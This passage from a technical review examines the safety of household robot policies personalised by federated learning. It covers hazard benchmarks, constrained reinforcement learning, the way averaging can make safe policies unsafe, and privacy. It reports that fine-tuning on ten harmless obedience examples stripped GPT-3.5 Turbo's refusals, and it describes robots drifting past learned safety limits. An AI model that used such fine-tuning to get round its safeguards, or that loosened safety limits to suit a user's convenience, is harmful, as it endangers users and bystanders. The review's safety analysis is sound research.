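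All of these results come from models that answer in words, and nobody has shown the same loss on a robot. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, but most VLAs learned by behaviour cloning, often from demonstrations in which nobody refused anything, so they may have no refusals to lose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, provide the closest evidence on VLAs. They paired harmless and hazardous tasks that need the same movements but differ in one object or recipient, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks only, and the policies got better at both kinds of task as training went on. In simulation, the strongest policy, π0, completed 36% of the harmless tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones by the end of training. It reached the last moment before the harm in 61% of the hazardous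 attempts, so poor execution prevented some of the accidents.

They then ran π0 on a real robot arm, 100 times for each instruction. They staged the hazards, using a soft mannequin as the baby and keeping an operator at the emergency stop.

| Task on the real arm | Harmless version completed | Hazardous version completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% |
| Insert an object into a slot or a power outlet | 33% | 25% |
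| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% |
| Throw something away (rubbish or valuables) | 42% | 41% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% |

These figures show that a policy's capacity for harm grew with its skill. They don't show that fine-tuning removed a refusal, because the training data contained no refusals. When Chen and colleagues mixed in generated demonstrations of the arm backing away, hazardous completions on the real arm fell to 0.4%, while harmless completions stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on actions suppresses or bypasses safety knowledge already in the backbone. They base this on a separate vision-language model recognising many of the hazards, which is weak evidence about what the tested policies had learned.

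If a personalised arm gets the same kind of training, it will get better at handovers in general. After a few months with the wheelchair user, it might pass a bread knife to a visiting child as smoothly as it passes the user a spoon.

The best evidence that a robot can stop obeying a limit it has learned comes from simulation. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated arm learned a series of jobs, such as operating a tap and pressing a button, near a coffee mug that it had to avoid tipping over. The rule about the mug never changed, but with constrained policy optimisation, an established method, violations jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, and again when it came back to the button later in the series.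 A second method, which penalised both tipping the mug and changing parameters that had mattered for earlier jobs, avoided the jumps, but its success rate was 14%, compared with 85% for the first. These controllers were trained for the experiment and were not VLAs, and the job changed abruptly every 2 million steps, whereas a household's routines would usually change more gradually.

Federated learning could turn small losses in how well a model keeps to a rule into large ones, which Oh and Bui (2026) call alignment erosion in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*. Local training in each home makes the model slightly worse at keeping to the rule, the server averages these models, and the next round starts from the result. Suppose the fleet starts with a score of 0.99 out of 1 for "wait until the user has gripped the object" and loses 0.005 each round. After 40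 rounds it would score 0.79, although each drop was small. The server may be unable to compute the score for any one client, because it doesn't see how that client's model behaves. Oh and Bui ran no experiment, so this steady accumulation is a hypothesis. Local training might instead lower the score once and then leave it there.

*FedDetox* (2026) warns that ordinary private messages, such as emotional emails, can act like an unintended poisoning attack if a federation trains a small language model on people's preferences without filtering their data.

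How a robot is personalised determines how far a loss of safe behaviour spreads. If the wheelchair user's robot arm keeps a private adapter, any loss affects only her home, but the evidence of it also stays there. pFedNavi uploads its personal layers, so a loss in one home would spread to every home in diluted form.

### A user can teach an unsafe preference

A user may teach a robot something dangerous because it is convenient. Suppose the wheelchair user finds her robot arm slow and keeps rewarding it for quicker handovers. If the arm brakes at 1 m/s², doubling its speed from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s quadruples its stopping distance from about 3 cm to 12.5 cm. She may never notice the longer stopping distance because she has learned to hold still while the arm approaches.

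Confirmations disappear in a similar way. Suppose the arm asks "Have you got it?" before it lets go, and in one handover out of 500 she hasn't. The question takes a couple of seconds every time. At 20 handovers a day, there is a 57% chance that the question will never be useful in two weeks of feedback. A robot that learns from her reactions would then have good evidence that confirmations annoy her and none that they prevent spills.

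In another experiment, Coursey and colleagues rewarded a simulated two-legged runner for running fast and set a speed limit of about 3.2 m/s. An ordinary reinforcement learner, trained on the reward alone, averaged 2,079 points with a violation score of 7,368. Constrained policy optimisation, which took the limit into account, scored 1,536 points with a violation score of 496. Protecting the parameters that had mattered for earlier tasks, without penalising speeding, still left a violation score of 6,423. User feedback that rewards only speed and convenience would give a home robot the same incentive to ignore safety limits.

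Training a model to be obedient can also change how it responds to requests the trainer never had in mind. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples, none with harmful content, that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to put following instructions first. After ten passes through them, the model gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 87.3% of the prohibited requests, up from 0%. The researchers designed these examples as an attack, and the result is for a chat model, but a user who keeps correcting her robot with "stop asking and just do it" produces data that would teach a similar lesson.

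Many preferences that look risky are reasonable. The wheelchair user needs the arm to come close to her lap, and an adult may accept some risk to herself in return for independence. If the robot lets go of a glass of cold water without asking, she might get a wet lap, and that risk should probably be hers to accept. The same habit is worse with a pan of hot soup, or when a carer is kneeling beside her. The robot may not learn these conditions along with the preference. If all her demonstrations involve cold drinks and nobody else in the room, the robot could learn either "let go early with cold drinks when she is alone" or just "let go early".

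Borazjani and colleagues list this kind of drift among the things to measure in a personalised fleet. They call it misalignment risk, the possibility that personalised updates diverge from the fleet's objectives or introduce unintended behaviour, but they don't specify a test for it. No study in this section had real users teach a robot their own preferences over weeks, so it isn't known how often people would teach unsafe ones.

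### A quiet home provides few lessons about rare hazards

Suppose a child's hand comes between the gripper and the object once in every 10,000 task attempts. An arm used 20 times a day would encounter this about once in 500 days, while the fleet of 1,000 arms would encounter it about twice a day. Sharing is therefore especially valuable for rare hazards, and adaptation to one home can undo the benefit. When the wheelchair user's arm trains only on her recordings, its loss does not reward keeping the right response to a child's hand. The parameters that produce that response also control other movements, so they can drift as the arm gets better at lap-height handovers.

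Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, measured this drift for ordinary skills. They started with a VLA that had learned 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it on one more, such as putting a pot on a stove, using about 45 demonstrations. The longer they trained it, the worse it got at tasks it had already learned, and eventually it got worse at the new task too. It also did much worse when they moved the objects, changed the background or added clutter. Adjusting the speed and length of training didn't fix the problem.

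Yadav and colleagues averaged a model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. On a real arm that learned to wipe a whiteboard and put plates in a rack, this gave a success rate about 40% higher in unfamiliar settings than the best earlier method. But they chose how much of each model to keep by testing in an unfamiliar scene. A household that wanted to do the same for a rare hazard would have to stage it.

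*Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in federated image classifiers. Two existing personalisation methods improved accuracy on the kinds of image each client had but substantially reduced it on the rest. This happened even when a method adapted only the final classifying step. A robot that shares its vision encoder and personalises only its last layers might therefore still lose the ability to respond to something its home never contains. A third method, which limited the influence of scarce local data, kept most of the broader accuracy.

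These experiments measured skills and image recognition, and did not test whether a robot still avoided a rare danger. It is therefore an inference that a robot that forgets tasks will also forget caution. Caution might survive more retraining, since stopping is a simpler response than placing a pot. But the problem could also be worse for caution, because the maker can replay a forgotten task to check it but may not have thought of the hazard. A limit enforced outside the learned policy would not be forgotten in this way.

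### Other people never agreed to the preferences

A robot arm that adapts to one user can endanger other people nearby. The wheelchair user lives alone, but other people are often in the room with her. The arm has learned that the space beside her is clear, because it usually is, so it could hit a carer who reaches across her to adjust a cushion while it is bringing a cup in low from the left. It has also learned to deliver things at the height of her lap, which is roughly the height of her four-year-old nephew's face when he visits on Sundays.

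A robot's overall success rate can hide worse performance for people other than its user. Oh and Bui define bias as the gap between a model's performance for two groups of people, and the same definition works inside one home. Suppose the original policy succeeded in 80% of handovers, whoever received the object. After adaptation, it succeeds in 95% of handovers to the user, who receives 95% of them, and in 50% of handovers to everyone else. The overall rate rises from 80% to about 93%, so a maker who saw only that figure would conclude that adaptation had worked, even though the gap between the user and everyone else had grown from 0 to 45 percentage points.

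The baby task in *HazardArena* tests whether a robot takes account of who is receiving an object, a basic requirement for protecting bystanders. On the real arm, π0 completed the dangerous handover almost as often as the harmless one, but never in 100 attempts after training on refusal demonstrations. In simulation, however, handing things to a baby was among the tasks where failures persisted after the same training. Chen and colleagues explain that the harmless and dangerous versions look nearly alike, so the policy has to work out the role of each object and person without an obvious visual cue.

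The simplest fix, having the arm return to its factory behaviour whenever it detects a second person, would take away the user's personalised handovers for most of her waking life if a carer is there ten hours a day, including when she most needs to show the carer that she can manage. A rule that treated the carer, the nephew and a plumber differently would require the robot to tell them apart, which may mean storing information about people who never agreed to its presence, let alone to the user's preferences. To avoid collisions, the arm only needs to detect that a person is within reach, and perhaps whether that person is small.

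The toddler's family has the opposite problem. The parents chose the robot and taught it their habits, but the toddler, who is most exposed to it, is too young to consent or to give feedback the robot could learn from.

### A robot can reveal things to people in the room

Federated learning is meant to keep a household's recordings from people outside, but it doesn't stop the robot from revealing something about its user to a guest. The wheelchair user's robot arm has learned to hold a glass for three seconds while her grip closes, and a visiting colleague who sees this learns something about her condition. If the robot also speaks, it might ask her in front of the colleague whether her hand is better today.

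A robot could infer and reveal facts about its user that nobody told it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that sees a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen and infers that its user has diabetes. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, they argue that such inferences are the most neglected privacy problem for embodied agents. Blurring the camera images might prevent the inference, but it could also prevent the robot from helping.

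The proposal builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this view, whether sharing information violates someone's privacy depends on the norms of the setting, not on the information alone. The norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. If the robot tells the user's nurse that the user missed her medicine, it may be following the norms of care. The same message to the user's colleague would have the wrong recipient. A yes-or-no setting for sharing health data can't distinguish these cases.

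Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore want the robot to learn each user's norms. It would choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, C_{\text{privacy}}(s_t, I_t, a_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards helpful action, $C_{\text{privacy}}$ is the privacy cost, and $\lambda$ is how much this user cares about privacy relative to help. The state $s_t$ includes who is present. The symbol $I_t$ stands for what the robot has inferred, so the cost can apply to forming a sensitive conclusion as well as to acting on one. Suppose a spoken medicine reminder is worth 1, and the privacy cost is 0 when the user is alone and 4 when a guest is there. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reminder scores 1 when she is alone and 1 − 2 = −1 with the guest, so the robot waits or finds a quieter way. A user with $\lambda = 0.1$ would get the reminder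 either way.

The robot would learn $\lambda$ and the cost function from three kinds of feedback. Users can give instructions in advance, such as never to look at the papers on the desk. They can object after a mistake by telling the robot that something was private. They also give frequent but hard-to-interpret hints, such as lowering their voice or turning the robot to face the wall.

The main objection is that a robot can learn the wrong privacy rule, and Zhang, Li and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. A rule that works in a home office may fail when a guest walks in, because the robot has never encountered a guest there. Feedback is ambiguous, since a user who says nothing may not have noticed the leak. The user can correct the robot only after the colleague has heard the sensitive remark, and saying "that's private" in front of him confirms that it was true. Users could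 also train a robot to disregard ethical boundaries, which is the same problem as unsafe preferences about speed, applied to information.

Another weakness of the formula is that a big enough benefit outweighs any breach of privacy. If the robot came to value the reminder at 3 instead of 1, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ the score with the guest present would be 3 − 2 = 1, and it would speak. Speaking might be right for a life-saving drug and wrong for a vitamin pill, but the robot's decision depends on numbers it has estimated from a few awkward moments.

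Norms also change, and people in the same house disagree about them. A parent may ask the robot to monitor a teenager's room, while the teenager may want the robot kept out. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest a separate model of each person, a fixed order of priority or a negotiation between them, without choosing one. They also want robots to be able to erase old inferences, such as a diagnosis that later proved mistaken, but note that removing one inference without damaging the rest of what a model has learned remains unsolved. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, so it provides no evidence on how often a learned rule would fail.

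Fixed settings are crude, but their mistakes are predictable, so a user can discover them before a guest arrives. A reasonable compromise would be to fix a few rules, such as never mentioning health in front of strangers, and let learning make them stricter but not looser. The user would still need a way to change the rules deliberately, because she may want the robot to tell a paramedic everything.

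## Can training across many homes respect each home's safety limits?

A safety rule that learning can tighten but never loosen is harder to enforce across a fleet than on one robot, because the server combines policies trained under different limits, and federated averaging does not check whether the combined policy satisfies any of them. Several groups have tried to build the limits into training, mostly with reinforcement learning, because a robot that learns this way can count its own mistakes. The results come from simulation or standard datasets unless the text mentions a physical robot.

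### A budget for unsafe behaviour

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the robot collects a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, which could be 1 when the arm touches a person and 0 otherwise. Jin, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity*, write the expected totals for a policy $\pi$ as

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

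and training looks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The safety budget $d$ is the largest expected cost allowed per task attempt. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the cost counts contacts, a budget of 0.05 allows an average of one contact per 20 attempts. An arm that makes 20 attempts a day could touch someone once a day on average, so this budget makes sense only for light brushes.

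The usual solution puts a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost and maximises

$$L(\lambda,\pi) = J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big)$$

The robot improves its policy using the current penalty weight, then measures the policy's safety cost. It raises the weight if the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under.

Suppose a robot arm chooses only its speed $v$, as a fraction of its top speed. Its reward is $2v - v^2$, and it makes $0.2v^2$ contacts per attempt, against a limit of 0.05. With no penalty for contacts, it moves at full speed and makes 0.2 contacts, which is 0.15 over the limit. If each update changes the penalty per contact by ten times the excess, the first update raises the penalty to 1.5, which lowers the best speed to 0.77 and the contacts to 0.12. The arm exceeds the limit in every round until the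 penalty settles at 5, where it moves at half speed and makes 0.05 contacts.

### Two safe policies can average to an unsafe one

Suppose two wheeled robots in two homes each face a table 1.2 metres wide that stands 1.5 metres ahead. Each has a linear policy with one weight, and it steers by $w$ degrees whenever the table is straight ahead. One robot has learned $w = -30$ and passes on the left, and the other has learned $w = 30$ and passes on the right. If the robots are 40 cm wide, they need to steer at least 28 degrees to clear the table, so each policy would be safe in either home. If the server averages the two policies with equal weight, it gets $w = 0$, and both robots drive into the table. If it weights them by sample count instead, the averaged policy clears the table only when one home has at least about 97% of the samples.

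This happens because the safe set is not convex. A set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. Here, angles beyond 28 degrees on either side are safe, but those in between are not. The average of two safe policies is certain to be safe only if the safe set is convex. Some of the guarantees below assume convexity, so they don't apply to the table example.

The effect is less direct in a deep network, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their actions. The networks in a federated round also start from a common model, so if that model already passes on the left, a little local training will probably leave both copies passing on the left. A policy can also output probabilities instead of one angle. For their smallest problems, Jin and colleagues average the probabilities, which here would give a robot that goes left half the time and right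 half the time. That is safe if the robot chooses only once, but if it chooses again several times a second, it may zigzag into the table. Knowing that two networks are safe is not enough to tell whether their average is safe, so someone has to run the averaged network to find out.

Duan and colleagues' stacking arms, which had opposite wrist rotations, may have had a mild version of this problem, although the study measured success, not safety.

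Averaging can also weaken behaviour that only a few robots have learned. *When Human Corrections Travel* (Subbaraju, Zaland and Bhuyan, 2026), a position paper without experiments, describes three robots that insert panels alongside people. A person physically guides robot A away from someone's hand. Robot B completes many easy insertions and receives only reports of success. Robot C has a different gripper, and someone tells it to slow down, which could be a safety need or a personal preference. The combined model could insert panels better on average while avoiding hands less reliably on robot A, or it could pass C's timing to a robot that then lets go too early. Subbaraju and colleagues want developers to report results for the worst-affected robot alongside average success. They say their case would weaken if ordinary averaging preserved rare defensive behaviour on every robot.

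### What one shared policy costs

When homes have different safety limits, success can mean either one shared policy that satisfies every home's limit or a separate policy for each home that satisfies that home's limit. Separate policies also need a common minimum level of safety that no household can opt out of.

Suppose the couple accept 0.10 contacts per attempt, the wheelchair user 0.05 and the toddler's parents 0.01. If all three arms behave like the arm above, these are the best speeds and rewards, with a floor that caps every budget at 0.05:

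| Home | Budget | Own policy, no floor | One shared policy | Own policy, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple | 0.10 | speed 0.71, reward 0.91 | speed 0.22, reward 0.40 | speed 0.50, reward 0.75 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.05 | speed 0.50, reward 0.75 | speed 0.22, reward 0.40 | speed 0.50, reward 0.75 |
| Toddler's family | 0.01 | speed 0.22, reward 0.40 | speed 0.22, reward 0.40 | speed 0.22, reward 0.40 |

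Everyone who shares the policy has to keep to the limit set by the toddler's family, so the couple lose more than half their reward. Limiting only the fleet's average cost would be worse for the toddler. The average budget is 0.053, so the shared arm would move at a speed of 0.52 and touch people in the toddler's home more than five times as often as the parents allow.

The home with the smallest budget is also not always the strictest. A household with a budget of 0.10 and a crowded kitchen might need a slower arm than the toddler's family. A shared policy that took each home's budget as an input could move faster where possible instead of slowing down in every home, but none of the methods below works that way.

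### Training one policy to satisfy every limit

Jin and colleagues' method is for agents that each see only their own limit. Agent $i$ of $N$ maximises a local expression

$$L_i(\lambda_i,\theta) = \frac{1}{N} J_r(\theta) + \lambda_i\,\big(d_i - J_{c_i}(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ holds the policy's parameters and the price $\lambda_i$ applies only to that agent's cost. Each agent tries out the shared policy, improves it at its own price, adjusts the price and repeats this a few times. The server then averages the policies, and each agent keeps its price for the next round. The $N$ local expressions add up to the full Lagrangian, so the average of the agents' small steps points roughly where a single agent that knew every limit would go.

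The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare. It also assumes strong duality, which means that finding the right penalty weights for the limits solves the original problem. Finally, it assumes that all agents share the same reward and physics. That fits robots in identical rooms, even if one detects contacts and another detects broken glass, but not robots in 1,000 different homes.

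Under these assumptions, the bound on expected excess cost has the form

$$\tilde{O}\Big(\frac{N}{\sqrt{T}}\Big) + \text{a fixed error}$$

with other constants left out, where $T$ is the number of training steps. With ten times as many agents, the same bound takes a hundred times as many steps. The fixed error comes from limited data and from the limits of the policy's design, and no amount of further training removes it. The bound also applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. Suppose the budget is 0.05, and half of those policies make 0.10 contacts per attempt while the other half make none. The expected cost is exactly on budget, but the household has an even chance of receiving a policy at twice its limit.

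Jin and colleagues tested the method with neural networks on small control problems such as CartPole, in which a simulated cart moves to keep a pole upright. Being in certain positions on the track counted toward a safety limit. Agents that trained alone met the limit they were trained on but broke the other. The federated policy met both and matched the reward of an agent trained on every limit.

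Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, drop the prices. When a client is offline its price goes out of date, and they argue that this makes training unstable. Their method works with each client's violation $g_i = J_{c_i} - d_i$, which is positive when the client is over budget. In every round, the server combines the violations, with weights

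$$q_i = \frac{e^{\alpha g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha g_j}}$$

If the combined violation is within a tolerance, all the clients train on the task for that round. Otherwise they all train to reduce their costs, and the server uses the same weights to combine their updates.

Suppose a shared policy makes 0.05 contacts per attempt in each of the three homes. The violations are −0.05 for the couple, 0 for the wheelchair user and 0.04 for the toddler's family. Their plain average is −0.003, so a server that checked it would keep training for speed. With $\alpha = 100$, the toddler's family has 98% of the weight and the combined violation is 0.039. The server switches to reducing contacts, and the family's update dominates the next model. This weighting requires the server to have a figure for how far each home is over its limit, which plain averaging would not provide.

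A large $\alpha$ can make training unstable. Luo and colleagues give an example with two clients that pull one parameter in opposite directions. The parameter settles smoothly if $\alpha$ times the step size is at most 1, but if the product is above 2, the parameter jumps from side to side forever because the worst-off client changes every round.

Luo and colleagues prove that, when every client takes part, the final model's worst-client violation is below a chosen tolerance with high probability. The proof assumes that all the costs are convex functions of the parameters. The final model is an average of models from many rounds. Averaging is harmless under that assumption, but it caused the problem with the table.

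When only some clients take part in each round, the proof also requires many clients to be nearly as badly off as the worst one. A fleet in which only one home has a toddler does not meet this condition. If one arm in ten takes part in each round, that home's arm is missing from nine rounds in ten. The bound can be extended to cover a single outlier among 1,000 homes, but its error term is then larger than the gap between that home and the others, so it gives no useful guarantee.

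Luo and colleagues tested their method on CartPole with ten clients. Four had Earth's gravity, three had Mars's and three had Jupiter's, with different poles. A client incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which its cart was in one of five forbidden zones or its pole leaned more than 6 degrees, and the budgets ranged from 25 to 35. The worst client's violations averaged 306.6, 19% below the 379.2 for an existing method that limits only the average. Luo and colleagues write that their method keeps the most vulnerable clients within their safety envelopes, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of 306.6. They do not define the unit of that figure. If it is the excess cost per episode, the worst client's excess was more than eight times the largest budget. If it is a total over training, it doesn't show whether the final policy kept to the limit. Return rose from 61.0 to 69.7, a small gain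 next to standard deviations of nearly 70.

The clearer evidence comes from a medical classification task in which each client had a limit on its errors for one class. A standard switching method met the limit on average but consistently broke it for the worst client, while the softmax version met it in both cases.

Switching also depends on measuring costs accurately. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) also uses CartPole with a separate budget for each client, and each client estimates its cost from a batch of eight. Smoothing the estimates over time helped the reward rise faster. Batches that small would mislead the server when contacts are rare. A policy that touches someone in 5% of attempts, five times the limit set by the toddler's family, would show no contact in about two-thirds of batches of eight attempts.

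### Giving each home its own model

Ebrahimi, Burbano and Yousefian (2026), in *A Locally Penalized Cross-Estimate Federated Method with Guarantees for Constrained Personalized Learning*, point out that a model that satisfies every limit may be too cautious to be useful or may not exist. For example, one user may only be able to take objects that the arm brings within 20 cm of her, while another household's limit may keep the arm 50 cm from everybody. Ebrahimi and colleagues give each client $i$ its own model $x_i$ and a private set $X_i$ of permitted models, and solve

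$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_m} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \Big( f_i(\bar{x}) + \frac{\sigma_i}{2}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}\rVert^2 \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \in X_i$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of all $m$ models, $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\sigma_i$ sets how close its model stays to the average.

The method applies each client's loss to the average model, whereas Ditto applies it to the client's personal model. Clients' models therefore differ mainly because of their limits and reflect little of their individual preferences. For one parameter, the couple's data favoured 1.9, the toddler's family's 2.1 and the wheelchair user's 3.0. If the toddler's parents set a limit of 2.0 and every $\sigma_i$ is 1, the solution gives the toddler's family 2.0 and both other homes 2.33. The wheelchair user's robot gets the same value as the couple's because neither home has a limit that binds.

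To solve the problem without revealing the permitted sets, each robot stores an estimate of every robot's model, but pulls only its own model towards its own permitted set. The server then averages the estimates of each robot's model separately and sends all the averages back to every robot.

This would be impractical for a large fleet. Even with the compact add-on for π0.5, a collection for 1,000 arms would be 240 GB, which would take almost three days to transfer at 1 MB per second. Keeping the limits private also protects households less than it might seem, because each would receive an estimate of every other household's model. If a household's limits have pushed its model away from the average, that model gives some indication of those limits.

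The theory assumes convex losses and convex permitted sets, and bounds the expected squared distance between each model and its set. This distance shrinks as training continues, but the bound does not guarantee that it is exactly zero. The more serious limitation for robots is that the sets restrict the model's parameters rather than the robot's actions. The experiments used images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, and capped the total size of each client's weights. Nobody knows how to translate "keep 50 cm away from the toddler" into a convex set of weights for a network with billions of parameters.

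If someone did, a common minimum standard would be easy to add. The maker could define one set of acceptable models for the whole fleet and restrict each home to models that are in both that set and its own.

Work on personalised reinforcement learning has concentrated on reward. According to *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026), guarantees exist for methods that mix a shared policy with a local one, and for methods that share an internal representation under local output layers. In *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026), each agent trains its own policy to maximise its own reward. A proof that such training converges does not by itself ensure that any agent's safety cost stays within a limit. A home robot needs both its own policy and a limit on its behaviour, and none of these methods guarantees both.

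### Rare accidents inside the budget

Even a policy that keeps to its safety budget can cause accidents. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a limit on expected cost from a limit on the probability that an attempt ever leaves the safe set. Suppose one policy brushes against someone once in every 20 attempts, while another hits someone five times in one attempt out of 100 and never in the other 99. Both have an expected cost of 0.05 contacts per attempt, but 5% of the first policy's attempts include a contact, compared with 1% of the second's. Keeping the expected number of contacts below 0.05 guarantees that no more than 5% of attempts include one, but keeping the share of attempts with a contact below 5% does not guarantee an expected number below 0.05.

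A safety budget can also permit rare but serious harm. If a light brush counts as 1 and a serious blow as 100, a budget of 0.05 per attempt permits one serious blow in every 2,000 attempts. A fleet of 1,000 arms, each making 20 attempts a day, could strike ten people hard every day without any arm exceeding its budget.

Training can instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Suppose a quick handover is worth 10 in 99 attempts out of 100 and −90 in the one that causes a scald, while a slow handover is always worth 8. The quick one has the better average, 9 against 8, but its worst tenth of attempts averages 0, compared with 8 for the slow one. If the robot adds half of the CVaR to the average, the quick handover scores 9 and the slow one 12.

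To calculate this, the robot needs to predict the whole range of outcomes, not only the average. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) trains critics that predict this range for each situation. Each client sends its critic to a server for averaging and keeps its policy. This avoids averaging a policy that goes left with one that goes right, but averaging the critics can still hide a danger in one home. If one home's critic predicts 0 for the worst tenth of outcomes and nine other homes' critics predict 10, the plain average is 9, and the home with the real danger gets a critic that barely reflects it. Millard and colleagues call this mean-smearing and demonstrate it in a simple problem with a single decision.

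In their remedy, each client stores the predictions of its own recent critics and combines them into one reference range of outcomes, giving more weight to the more pessimistic ones. After each round of averaging, the client limits how far its critic can move from this reference.

They tested it on six simulated warehouses, in which three agents move objects around a grid with a hidden hazard, and on five simulated highways with different traffic.

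| Training method | Warehouse: attempts ending in catastrophe | Warehouse: return | Highway: attempts with an accident | Highway: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 3.23% | 483 | 81.1% | 23.2 |
| Averaged critics | 2.40% | 555 | 73.6% | 27.8 |
| Averaged critics with CVaR | 2.03% | 545 | 67.8% | 30.2 |
| Averaged critics with CVaR and local reference | 1.72% | 436 | 65.3% | 31.2 |

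The figures are averages over 30 runs. Even without the remedy, clients that shared critics were safer than clients that trained alone, which supports the case for pooling experience of rare hazards. In the warehouse, the full method cut catastrophes by nearly half compared with training alone, but its return was the lowest of the four. On the highway, it was the safest and had the highest return, probably because a crash there also ends the rewards from driving well.

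An accident still occurred in about two thirds of the highway attempts. The method does not set a risk limit for each client, so it can lower the risk in every home and still leave one home above its limit. Millard and colleagues show only that a client's critic stays near its reference, and they state that their theory does not cover the policy that the critic trains.

### Accidents during training

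Most of these methods aim for a safe policy at the end of training. In the speed example, the arm exceeded its budget in every round until the penalty reached the right level, and in a home each of those rounds would have involved real people. Trial and error also means trying actions whose results the robot cannot yet predict. Mestres and colleagues note that established methods, including the constrained policy optimisation that Coursey and colleagues tested, generally do not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit while it is learning.

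Their own method, which is for a single robot, does limit violations throughout training. Write $V_0$ for the loss on the task and $V_1$ for the safety violation, which is zero or below when the policy is within its limit. At each update, the robot chooses the change $\xi$ to its parameters that is closest to what task training alone would do, among those that satisfy

$$\alpha V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0$$

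Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The condition becomes stricter as the policy approaches its limit. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability any violation stays below a small margin through all $K$ updates. A designer can subtract this margin from the limit beforehand so that the policy stays within the original limit.

The guarantee requires a lot of data because the robot has to estimate how much it violates its safety limit from trial runs before every update. Suppose the limit is on the probability of an accident, the estimate must be within one percentage point, and the chance of failure over 1,000 updates must stay below 5%. The formula then requires at least 226,000 attempts per update. One arm making 20 attempts a day would need 31 years for a single update, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 11 days. A second condition, on the accuracy of the gradients,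 grows with the number of parameters and would be far more demanding for a VLA. These numbers come from a worst-case proof. Training usually works with much less data, but without the guarantee.

Mestres and colleagues therefore did their trial and error in simulation, where mistakes can't hurt anyone. They then transferred the policies without further training to a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They say the version they used in practice did not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

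The proof covers a policy that changes in small, controlled steps, but a household fleet's server would also average models from several homes. Averaging can move the policy across the unsafe gap in one step, as the two wheeled robots showed. The maker could test the averaged policy before sending it out, using a simulator that would have to include the toddler.

Most VLAs learn from demonstrations, which avoids the danger of exploration. But people who demonstrate a handover rarely hit anyone, so the recordings contain almost no unsafe events for a constraint to penalise. None of the experiments with these methods used a VLA. For now, a limit that must hold on every attempt has to be enforced by something outside the learned policy.

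## What can stop an unsafe action or a bad update that training let through?

A safety filter checks each action the learned policy proposes against a limit before the motors carry it out. The robot performs the proposed action if it respects the limit, and otherwise the closest action that does. Local training and aggregation change the policy's parameters but not the filter, so they cannot weaken it. A bad model update is harder to contain than an unsafe action, because it can also change how the robot behaves within the limits, where the filter does not intervene.

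### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Most recent filters for VLAs use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states as those where some function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ is zero or more. The robot stays safe if it always picks actions for which

$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. The value of $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it may not fall at all once it reaches zero.

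For an arm near a person, $h$ can be the distance $d$ to the person minus a floor $d_{\min}$. If $\alpha$ is a constant multiplier and the person stands still, the condition becomes

$$\text{closing speed} \le \alpha\,(d - d_{\min})$$

With a minimum distance of 0.5 m and $\alpha$ at 1 per second, an arm 0.8 m away may approach at up to 0.3 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m the arm has to stop. An arm that starts at 0.8 m and always approaches at the limit is 0.61 m away after one second and 0.54 m away after two. If it ends up at 0.4 m, the limit is −0.1 m/s, so it has to back away.

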